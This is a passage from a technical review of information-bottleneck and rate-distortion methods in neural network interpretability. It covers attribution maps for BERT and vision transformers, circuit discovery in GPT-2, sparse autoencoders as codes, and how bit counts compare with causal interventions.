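The choice of layer also affects the map. When Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck towards the input of VGG-16, the broom that the prediction was based on faded from the map. The Gaussian reference fits early layers poorly, so the method overestimates the information there and removes too much. It fits late layers better, but their coarse spatial grid makes the map blurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimise the bottleneck at a deep layer first, then search for an input mask that produces the same deep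 activations, and use the result to build a better reference distribution for the final map.

### Text, vision transformers and captions

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the per-sample method to BERT after fine-tuning it on several tasks. They placed the bottleneck after the ninth of its twelve layers and added up the information at each word's position to get that word's score. To test the scores, they removed the 11% of words with the highest scores and ran the original model, without noise, on the remaining text. A larger drop in the predicted probability means the removed words mattered more to the prediction.

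| | Film reviews (IMDB) | Entailment (MNLI, matched) | Entailment (RTE) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| Random scores | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The bottleneck did better than two widely used alternatives on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on news topics. This is good evidence about what the model uses, because the test changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. But it tests only the ranking of the words, not whether the numbers of bits are right.

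Jiang and colleagues also found that when β is extremely small, ranking words by their bottleneck scores works about as well as ranking them by the raw activations. A β that small adds almost no noise, so the map mostly shows how large the activations are. In one MNLI example, the word "never" scored highest for the prediction "contradiction" in most of the later layers. Negation is a known shortcut in that dataset, and the score doesn't show whether BERT used the word as a shortcut or used its meaning in the sentence.

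In a deep layer of a transformer, a position no longer represents just one word or image patch, because attention has moved information between positions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, show that maps from different layers can differ for the same prediction, and that no single layer is consistently best. For one photograph, an early layer's map highlights a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlight the top and the bottom of the wheels.

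CoIBA, the method of Hong and colleagues, gives each image patch one mixing weight and applies it across a range of layers, for example from the 4th to the 12th. It penalizes only the information passed at the first of these layers, because, they argue, later layers cannot receive more than that. The guarantee, as they state it, is that the information CoIBA discards is unnecessary in every targeted layer. This is stronger than a score of zero at one layer, where information from the patch may already have moved to another position. In the example above, however, the first three layers could still have moved information before it reached the bottleneck.

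CoIBA had the best scores on all ten vision transformers in a test that adds or deletes pixels in order of importance. On a standard model, deleting the most important pixels first gave an average probability of 13.0% for CoIBA and 17.2% for the single-layer bottleneck. Adding them first gave 62.6% and 59.1%, respectively.

Models such as CLIP measure how well a caption matches an image, so they have no class label to preserve. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) uses the caption instead, so the bottleneck keeps the parts of the image that match the text. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues object that the results vary between runs, depend heavily on β, and cannot show evidence against a match, because a KL divergence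 is never negative. In their example, the older method highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog. Zhu, Jin and colleagues remove the randomness by letting the noise shrink to zero, but in their formula the information grows as one over the noise variance, so in that limit the method no longer gives a finite number of bits.

Captions can also be wrong, and Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) point out in *TIB* that the objective rewards a bottleneck for preserving some link between image and caption even when the two are unrelated. This produces a forced explanation, a confident map for a match that doesn't exist. Their tempered bottleneck learns to estimate how unreliable each pair is and puts less weight on preserving the match in less reliable pairs.

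They tested it on images where the location of the described object was known, with accurate, incomplete and altered captions. The overlap between map and object was 16.3% for accurate captions and 11.8% for altered ones, compared with 14.2% and 8.7% for the 2023 method. The estimated unreliability was higher for mismatched pairs. It was also high at first for accurate but vaguely worded captions, then fell with further optimisation. The adjustment makes the maps more conservative, but equal scores on two pairs no longer mean the same thing, because the noise and the balance between match and compression now vary from pair to pair.

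### Noise that the network never saw in training

Noise added after training is unfamiliar to the network even when its mean and variance match those of real activations, because the noise is independent at every position and in every channel, whereas real activations vary together. The network's response to activations mixed with this noise might show more about how it handles unfamiliar input than about what it normally relies on.

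A common form of this objection, applied to methods that delete words, is that nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for one trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model.

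They then offer a stronger version of the objection. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask symbol. That symbol never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on things like the random starting weights. Every explanation compares the real prediction with this arbitrary output. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but these explanations partly reflect accidents of training.

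Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network in which this effect is known exactly, setting its weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours. They also added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and have random connections to the counting stage. These channels do nothing on normal images, but if a test paints over a pixel in a new colour, they change the output in a way unrelated to the pixel's normal role. *AttributionLab* concludes that the usual perturbation tests are unreliable, which also weakens the evidence from the degradation tests above.

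The objection affects high and low scores differently. Suppose a network ignores a region on normal images, but noise there disrupts its prediction. The optimiser then has to let the region's real activations through, so the region receives bits even though the network doesn't use its content. A high score is therefore weak evidence of use unless another test supports it. A zero score still shows that the network can reach the answer without information from the region, provided the prediction survives. It doesn't show that the network normally does so, since the noise may have removed evidence for another class, as the jump from 76% to 98% accuracy suggests.

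As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in training. They added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, and accuracy on six datasets fell by only 0.7 points on average. The models became much more robust to missing words, and explanation scores changed drastically. The equivalent for a bottleneck would be to train the network with noise in the chosen layer, but the bits would then describe the retrained network instead of the original.

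## Can bottlenecks find the components and pathways a model relies on?

A heatmap shows which parts of an input matter to a prediction, but not which parts of the network process them. Researchers can find those parts of the network by adding noise to its components instead of to regions of an image.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks that work on one token at a time. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for such studies, has 144 heads in 12 layers. We can draw such a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the paths from one component's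 output to a later component's input. A *circuit* is a small part of the graph that produces a particular behaviour.

### Noise on every head at once

Researchers using activation patching to find circuits usually test one component at a time. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores how components work together, and that patching needs new corrupted prompts designed for each task. Their method gives every attention head a mixing weight λ and optimises all the weights together. As in the image method, λ is the share of the head's activation that passes, and noise with the same mean and variance replaces the rest. Each λ applies to every prompt in the task, whereas the image method sets separate weights for each image.

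A second version puts a weight on every edge, so a head can send a clean signal to one later component and mostly noise to another.

Both versions minimise

D(original output ‖ noisy output) + β × average charge per component

The first term is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with noise. Because the target is the model's own output, the search needs neither correct answers nor corrupted prompts. The second term penalises information, and the appendix of *IBCircuit* derives the same formula for it as in the image method. The main text prints a different expression, which cannot be right. It takes the logarithm of the sum of −(1 − λ) over all components, but that sum is negative and has no real logarithm. It also squares a sum instead of adding up squares, so two heads with equal weights and standardised values of +1 and −1 would cancel out even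 though each passes information.

After training, Bian and colleagues rank the components by λ and keep the top k, choosing k themselves. They report no bit count for the resulting circuit. They could compute one from the weights, but it would depend on β and would not determine how many components to keep. The same weights can give a circuit of 20 heads or 60, depending on k. The bits therefore serve as a regulariser, a penalty that steers training towards simpler solutions, rather than measuring what the model relies on.

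The penalty also contributed less than the requirement to preserve the output. On one of Bian and colleagues' two tasks, removing the penalty made the method slightly worse at finding the heads that earlier researchers had identified, while removing the output requirement made it much worse.

### Results on GPT-2

The two tasks are standard tests for circuit discovery. In *indirect object identification*, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the *greater-than* task, it reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41.

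Bian and colleagues compared their method with several others. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes those that make little difference. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each component, all at once, and edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the components. To test a circuit, Bian and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from corrupted prompts, such as ones with different names. This test is a causal intervention that does not use the noise from training, but it does use corrupted prompts, which their search does not need.

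Results were mixed for circuits made of heads. On indirect object identification, the method kept a larger gap between the scores of the right and wrong names than its rivals did in small circuits, but a smaller gap in circuits with more than 90 heads. On the greater-than task, it was about as good as ACDC above 70 heads and worse with few heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

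For circuits made of edges, the method beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. On the greater-than task, the KL divergence from the full model's output stayed below 0.15 even with very few edges. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the method beat EAP on indirect object identification with circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges, about 1 to 3% of the total.

An independent test by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, was less favourable. They ran their own implementation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, removing 30% of the heads and MLPs. In the table, 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. The last column gives the share of 15 previously identified heads that appear among each method's 15 highest-scoring components. EAP-IG is a version of EAP that averages gradients over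 several steps.

| Method | Recovery with the rest patched | Recovery with the rest set to zero | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

IBCircuit recovered only half of the behaviour under patching, even though it kept 70% of the components. This may be because its training replaces components with neutral noise, whereas patching inserts activations that point to a different answer. Contextual decomposition, which traces contributions forward through the network, recovered most of the behaviour with none of the known heads among its top 15 components. Matching a known circuit is therefore not a reliable test of whether the selected components recover the behaviour.

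Seth and colleagues used a single random seed and do not present their results as a general ranking. They attribute ACDC's low score to forcing its edges into a fixed number of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reported the opposite order. With circuits of equal size, ACDC kept 79–99% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while EAP-IG kept 2–15%. So neither the favourable nor the unfavourable result for IBCircuit is much evidence of how it would rank on a new task.

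IBCircuit did better at identifying which components can be removed. Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of the heads and MLPs of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on yes-or-no questions. When they used IBCircuit to choose what to remove, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy, compared with 86.6% for EAP, 57.1% for EAP-IG and 51.9% for random choice. A standard gradient-based pruning score did slightly better than IBCircuit.

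Optimising all the weights together also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two heads supply the same evidence, the penalty favours keeping only one, so the unmodified model may still use a head with a low weight.

### A separate channel for each feature

The other approach is to train the model with the bottlenecks in place. The noise is then part of the model's normal operation, and the model learns to use the limited information that the bottlenecks let through.

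A single bottleneck on the whole input would not show where the information comes from, because the compressed signal can mix all the features. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, therefore put a separate noisy channel on each feature, before the features can interact. Training minimises

β Σ D(p(uᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r) − E[log q(y|u₁, …, uₙ)]

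Here uᵢ is the noisy message about feature xᵢ, r is a fixed reference distribution, and q is a network that predicts y from all the messages and can combine them in any way. Training starts with β close to zero and raises it until no information passes, so one run produces a series of models, each passing less information than the last.

This approach handles features that matter only in combination. For example, in the version of the toy network that answers whether its two numbers match, keeping both numbers adds a penalty of 2β and gains 1 bit of information about the answer. Ideal channels would therefore pass both numbers when β is below ½ and neither when it is above. Measuring the information between each number and the answer separately would miss both.

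Murphy and Bassett tested the method on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs, few enough to calculate the information in all 1,024 subsets of inputs. Each subset the method selected was the most informative of its size. The last input to lose its channel was the one that passed through the fewest gates to the output.

Their next paper, *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022), applied the method to tables of data. One model predicted the number of bicycles rented from 12 features, such as the hour, the season and the temperature. With a total of 2 bits, it distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and roughly separated hot from cold. With 4 bits, it also distinguished working days from other days and the morning commute from the evening one, and it predicted about as well as an additive model, which sums a separate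 effect for each feature. When the bottlenecks barely restricted information, its typical error was 38 bicycles, compared with 100 for the additive model.

These bit counts can also be fairly precise. In *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023), Murphy and Bassett's upper and lower bounds on the information in each channel differed by only about 0.01 bits. The bounds were this close because each channel usually carried a bit or less, far below the maximum that can be certified from a sample.

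The counts do not show what the model does with the information. In the paper on tables, Murphy and Bassett warn that the method cannot support claims such as "changing input A to input B changes output C to output D". For example, we can learn that a channel carries half a bit about temperature to the model, but not whether warm weather raises or lowers the forecast.

### Bottlenecks inside a vision transformer

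Murphy applied the same idea to the internal paths of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Murphy put a bottleneck on the output of each of the 36 attention heads in a small model, just before it enters the residual stream. Only attention moves information between patches, so the bottlenecks measure all the information that passes between them. Murphy trained a separate model for each value of β.

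The models learned to sort images into 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 69.2% without attention, when each patch contributed to the answer independently, and 78.2% for an ordinary vision transformer. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches, or roughly 28 bits per image of 196 patches, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points above the model without attention. One nat per patch, or about 280 bits per image, added about 2 more points. Most of the accuracy thus required no communication between patches, and the first few bits improved accuracy far more per bit than later ones.

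Under the strongest penalty, only one head remained active, meaning it passed more than 0.01 nats for at least one patch. As Murphy loosened the penalty, the number of active heads rose to 4, 14 and then 36. The single active head's message amounted to one positive or negative number, and large negative values seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the image. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. The more copies there were, the further the head's message shifted in the negative direction. Both of the other models Murphy trained with this penalty also developed a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

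In this model, a count near zero means that a head passes almost no information to the rest of the model, because the noise is always present. With a bottleneck added after training, it would show only that the model can do without the information. High counts are also better evidence here that the model uses the information, since training penalises every bit that does not improve the predictions. But they are still upper bounds, and the experiment with copied patches was needed to establish what the head responded to.

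### Measuring a different model

The disadvantage is that the measurements describe a new model. Suppose every circle in the training data is red and every square is blue, and a deployed network adds a number for shape and a number for colour to choose an answer. A network trained with a penalty on each bit can answer equally well from one of these numbers, using 1 bit instead of 2, and may drop colour. Finding that colour carries zero bits in the new network therefore wouldn't show that the deployed network ignores colour.

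Murphy's results suggest that this is a practical concern. The message about repetition reappeared in models with weaker penalties, but less clearly. When Murphy compared the four active heads of one model with the 14 of a less restricted one, few pairs were strongly similar. Even models trained with bottlenecks but no penalty were about one point less accurate than the ordinary transformer. Training a new model for every information budget also takes a lot of compute, and the models closest to normal accuracy are again hard to interpret because they use so many heads.

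Other ways of building simplicity into a model involve the same trade-off. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits these models used for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. But weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

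*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a compromise approach by training an existing model further until it uses few attention connections. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this left about 0.4% of the connections without increasing the original pretraining loss. However, the simplified model has different weights from the original, and it may arrive at its predictions differently even if it predicts text equally well on average.

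Gao and colleagues try to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training it together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training objective is to reproduce the ordinary model's output even when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary, but models trained with a bottleneck need a similar check. Without evidence that a restricted model computes its answers as the deployed one does, its bit counts are only hypotheses about the deployed model. Noise added after training at least acts on the deployed model's own weights.

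## What do rate-distortion analyses show about what a model keeps and what it uses?

An information bottleneck penalizes each bit. Rate-distortion theory instead gives the fewest bits needed to keep error within a fixed limit. That number depends on where the analyst measures the error. Limiting the error in reconstructing a layer's activations gives the number of bits needed to describe what the layer holds. To find how many bits the later layers need, the analyst limits the change in the model's output instead.

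### Two features and two kinds of error

For a Gaussian signal with variance σ² and an average squared error of at most D, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

Halving the typical error divides D by four, so it always takes one more bit. Once D reaches σ², the signal takes no bits, because guessing the mean every time is accurate enough.

Suppose a representation consists of two independent Gaussian features, A with variance 16 and B with variance 1, and the network's output equals B. If each feature may have an average squared error of 0.25, A takes ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits and B takes ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If the limit of 0.25 applies to the output instead, A takes no bits, because the output doesn't depend on it.

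| What the analyst limits | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|
| An error of 0.25 in each feature | 3 | 1 |
| A total error of 2 across both features | 2 | 0 |
| An error of 0.25 in the output | 0 | 1 |

The middle row shows that a reconstruction limit can leave out a feature the network uses, which is worse than including an unused one. When a total error of 2 is allowed, the shortest code drops B, the only feature the network uses, because A varies so much more. The number of bits also depends on scale, as it does with added noise. Making A ten times as large adds 3.3 bits at the same error.

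Error can also be defined as the information lost about a chosen target. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) uses this definition to treat the information bottleneck as a rate-distortion problem.

### Limiting the change in the output

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, limit the error in a classifier's output. For an image x with class score Φ(x), they keep a set S of pixels and fill in the rest at random, which gives an image y. The distortion and the rate-distortion function are

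D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

R(ε) = the size of the smallest set S with D(S) ≤ ε

The rate here is measured in pixels instead of bits, so a pixel that only has to be roughly dark counts as much as one whose exact shade matters.

In the toy network, let the score be 1 for "circle" and 0 for "square". Keeping the shape and randomising the colour gives a distortion of 0. Keeping the colour and randomising the shape changes the score by 1 half the time, which gives a distortion of ½ × ½ = 0.25. The method therefore selects only the shape.

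The result also depends on how often random inputs produce the same answer. Suppose a network outputs "dog" if either of two detectors fires, and each fires independently on half of all random fillings. If we keep nothing from a picture of a dog, the network still outputs "dog" three times in four, and the distortion is 0.125. If ε is at least 0.125, the smallest set is therefore empty, although the network's answer depends on the picture.

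Finding the smallest set is very hard in the worst case. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times larger than necessary, and Macdonald and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. In practice they give each pixel a relevance score s between 0 and 1 and mix it with noise in that proportion, as information bottleneck attribution does with activations. They then minimise distortion plus a penalty on the scores:

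D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ

The scores form the relevance map. The penalty is the sum of these scores, not an estimate of bits like the bottleneck's penalty. The target is the network's own output score, so the map for a misclassified image explains the mistaken prediction rather than the correct class.

To test the maps, Macdonald and colleagues started from random images, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the score returned to its original value. They compared their maps with those from seven other methods on 50 images from each of two datasets. On handwritten digits, distortion fell fastest with their maps. On colour photographs, their maps were best when only a few pixels had been restored, but not throughout. The test favours their method because the method optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures.

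Both the definition and the test intervene on the inputs of an unchanged network, so they provide evidence about what it uses. But that evidence concerns pixels and doesn't identify internal features. Random pixels, like bottleneck noise, are also unlike what the network was trained on.

Later versions change what the mask covers. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to audio and simulated cities, and applies the mask to other representations of the input. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) masks wavelet coefficients, which describe edges and smooth areas, and *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares wavelet maps with pixel maps on misclassified images. *An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) uses the pixel version to explain a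 medical classifier. All of these methods randomise what the mask leaves out and observe the model's output.

### How many bits a language model passes between layers

In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), de Andrade, Harell and Bajić measured how a model's output changes with the number of actual bits used to encode its activations. They split GPT-2 Small between two devices and compressed the activations that one sends to the other. They measured distortion by perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. After the third of the model's 12 blocks, 150 bits per token gave the same perplexity as the uncompressed 12,288 bits.

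Even 150 bits is far more than necessary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying a token takes at most 15.6 bits, and a receiver with the tokens and the weights could recompute the activations exactly. Most of the 150 bits therefore reflect how hard the activations are to compress with this kind of code.

The same problem affects comparisons between layers, so a bit count that rises with depth doesn't mean that deeper layers hold or use more information. Deeper layers took more bits for the same perplexity, although the data-processing inequality implies that an ideal code would never need more. The researchers explain this in terms of usable information, arguing that activations in deeper layers of a transformer spread out and become harder for a limited code to predict. In an image classifier without attention, the number of bits fell with depth.

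The experiment also appears to train GPT-2 itself with a penalty on bits, since the code rounds the layer's activations and has no separate stage that could shrink them first. If so, the bit count describes a model that has learned to work with fewer bits. Running the rest of the model on the compressed activations confirms that those bits are enough but doesn't show which features they describe.

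### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned feature directions from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat it as a code. Alice sends Bob a list of the active features and their strengths, and Bob adds up the corresponding directions. If L₀ features are active, the dictionary has M entries and each strength takes B bits, the length is at most about

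L₀ (B + log₂ M)

One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 active features per token from a dictionary of 25,000. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to identify it in the dictionary, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder loses 7% of the variance in the activations. For a given variance, a Gaussian signal is the hardest to compress, so by the Gaussian formula an ideal code with the same 7% error would need at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,470 bits, and fewer if the activations are correlated. The autoencoder's code is therefore not clearly shorter than a conventional one could be. Its main advantage is that people may be able to interpret its parts.

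Researchers can also use description length to choose between autoencoders. The usual training objective favours few active features and therefore ever larger dictionaries. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but by the formula, specifying that feature and its strength would take about 2,000 bits.

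A similar trade-off applies when an autoencoder splits concepts into narrower ones. Suppose "French" and "food" each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Encoding them as two separate features takes 0.94 bits per token. An autoencoder could instead use three features: "French" without "food", "food" without "French", and "French food". Splitting them this way lowers the average number of active features per token from 0.20 to 0.19, so a pure sparsity penalty favors it, but the code takes 0.95 bits. If the two concepts instead occur together on 5% of tokens, the three features take only 0.86 bits, and splitting gives the shorter code.

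Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle by training autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and comparing autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries contained dots and fragments, very large ones contained nearly whole digits, and the one with the shortest code contained pen strokes. These features describe the images, and the experiment included no network that could be tested for using them. For language models, the researchers also suggest putting the autoencoder's reconstructions into the model and limiting the increase in its loss, which would measure distortion at the output.

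### The same autoencoder trained on different errors

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small without changing the model's weights. An ordinary autoencoder learned to reconstruct the layer's activations. An *end-to-end* autoencoder learned to preserve the model's predictions when the autoencoder's output replaced those activations. A third version learned to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers. The table compares three autoencoders that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

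| Training target | Active features per token | Features used at all | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end one to preserve the predictions equally well. If we assume 7 bits per strength, the description-length formula gives about 1,500 bits per token for the ordinary autoencoder and 590 for the end-to-end one. We would expect this difference from the example with features A and B, because much of the information needed for reconstruction has little effect on the output.

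The rest of GPT-2 runs on the replaced activations, so this experiment intervenes on the model. It shows that the smaller set of features is enough to produce the same predictions, though the model may reach them in an unusual way. With the end-to-end autoencoder, the activations in later layers differed much more from the originals, and the features varied between random seeds. The third version largely corrected the later activations but needed about nine more active features, so it is a better guide to the model's normal computation. Ablating individual features would test their roles more directly.

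### Counting features by their activity

*Superposition* is a network's use of overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It takes each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs and computes the number of *effective features*:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so in a two-neuron layer it is 2 for the first example and 1.3 for the second.

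In 100 small networks that compressed 20 known features into five neurons, the measure, F, correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the networks' weights. On larger networks, F depends on the autoencoder, and it kept growing with the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was too weak. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks under identical settings instead of reading F as a literal count.

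A feature's activation is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. In the example with features A and B, A would account for 80% of the total activation, although it has no effect on the output. The paper assumes that a feature's activation reflects its importance, but the autoencoder learns only what matters for reconstruction.

The paper uses the measure to test the hypothesis that superposition makes networks vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If the hypothesis is right, training on such examples should reduce superposition. It did in small networks on harder tasks, but in large networks on easy tasks the number of effective features rose, sometimes doubling. This is evidence against a simple link, but it doesn't settle what causes vulnerability. The direct test is to restrict superposition and then measure robustness, which the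 paper leaves to future work.

### Features that mix several meanings

An autoencoder with few active features and a small error may still have features that each stand for several concepts. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) call this polysemanticity and study it alongside rate (the average number of active features) and distortion (the reconstruction error). They prove that requiring less polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. They also show when this requirement makes them worse in a simplified model with perpendicular concept directions.

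The cause is how often concepts occur together. Suppose the data contain three concepts, "French", "food" and a third, but the dictionary has room for only two features. One feature represents the third concept, and the other can represent either "food" alone or a blend of "French" and "food". If "food" occurs with "French" on 6% of tokens and without it on 4%, the "food" feature misses "French" on the 6%, while the blend wrongly adds it on the 4%. The two make equally large errors when "French" occurs alone, so the blend has the lower total error.

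This matters for measuring reliance because a model may use only one of the concepts blended into a feature. The bits assigned to that feature then can't show which concept the model uses, and ablating the feature removes both.

Mencattini and colleagues also use the theory to check common interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on Gemma language models. They compare pairs in which one autoencoder has no more active features and no more error than the other, and expect its features to be at least as mixed. AutoInterp, which uses a language model as a judge, gave the opposite order in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the theorem concerns the purest autoencoder possible within each limit on rate and error. An actual autoencoder that is worse on both may also have more mixed features, so the result is only weak evidence against the score. None of these tests intervenes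 on the language model.

### Compression across whole language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply the idea to language models as a whole. They measure how much information a model's representations contain about the text up to and including the current token, which they call *complexity*, and about the text after it, which they call *expressivity*. They define *optimality* as expressivity divided by complexity. A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that the model keeps little about earlier text except what helps predict later text.

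To estimate these quantities, Conklin and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1 and compare it with 100 random directions. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so each vector belongs partly to every direction. Averaging these probabilities over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to compute. The information about a token is this entropy minus the average entropy when the distribution is computed over occurrences of one token at a time. They then average over layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and are not in bits.

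The researchers followed the OLMo2 models through training using checkpoints released by the developers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about later text rose first, and then information about earlier text fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress much in the second phase.

Across 47 open models, the rank correlation with average scores on six benchmarks was −0.38 for complexity, 0.08 for expressivity and 0.52 for optimality. It was highest, at 0.76, for information about whether people had preferred or rejected a response. Optimality did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07), but preference information predicted it moderately (0.39).

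A fall in complexity may mean only that the directions of the model's vectors have moved closer together, not that the model is "forgetting" information. This is because the estimator is a softer form of the binning used in information-plane analyses, and it ignores the vectors' length. Conklin and colleagues say that they do not estimate the true entropy and that their figures are meant for comparisons on the same data.

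Their claim that models approach an optimal compression is harder to support. They treat equal complexity and expressivity as the limit, which is correct only if the earlier text includes everything the representation depends on. To make the calculation feasible, they use at most four tokens on each side, but the representations can depend on up to 512. Rare sequences also push the ratio of expressivity to complexity towards 1. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, both would equal the overall entropy minus the average entropy of a single vector, so the ratio would be 1 for any model. This may partly explain why longer sequences appeared closer to optimal.

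The distortion here is measured against the text that actually follows, not the model's own prediction, so a representation can score well for information that later layers ignore. The benchmark results are also only correlations between models that differ in many other ways. Conklin and colleagues didn't remove or change any of the measured information to see whether performance would drop.

### Curves inferred from mistakes

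Researchers can also infer a rate-distortion curve without looking inside a model. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) used the mistakes that people and 18 vision models made when sorting degraded images into 16 categories. They inferred how serious each mistake was from how often each category was confused with each of the others, and then calculated the curve. Most families of models had steeper curves that bent more sharply than people's. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve bent more sharply.

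The curves describe behaviour but do not identify which features produce it. Caglar and colleagues found that their inferred costs correlated with distances between the models' internal representations, but did not change those representations to test whether they caused the mistakes.

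## How do bit counts compare with causal interventions?

Four small networks show how bit counts and causal interventions can disagree. Each network has two units, u and v, that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it outputs +1 or −1. The units are independent except in the redundant network.

In the *ignored* network, the answer depends on a third unit and not on u or v. In the *copied* network, the answer is +1 if u is zero or more and −1 otherwise. In the *redundant* network, u and v always hold the same value, and the answer is +1 if their sum is zero or more. In the *exclusive-or* network, the answer is +1 if the product of u and v is zero or more, so it is −1 only when u and v have opposite signs.

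The table shows each method's result for u. Ablation replaces a unit's value with its mean, which is 0. Patching replaces u's value with the opposite value, copied from another run. The percentages are the share of inputs on which the answer changes.

| Network | Probe for u's value | Information between u and the answer | Ablating u | Ablating u and v | Patching u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
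| Copied | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Redundant | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 50% | 100% |

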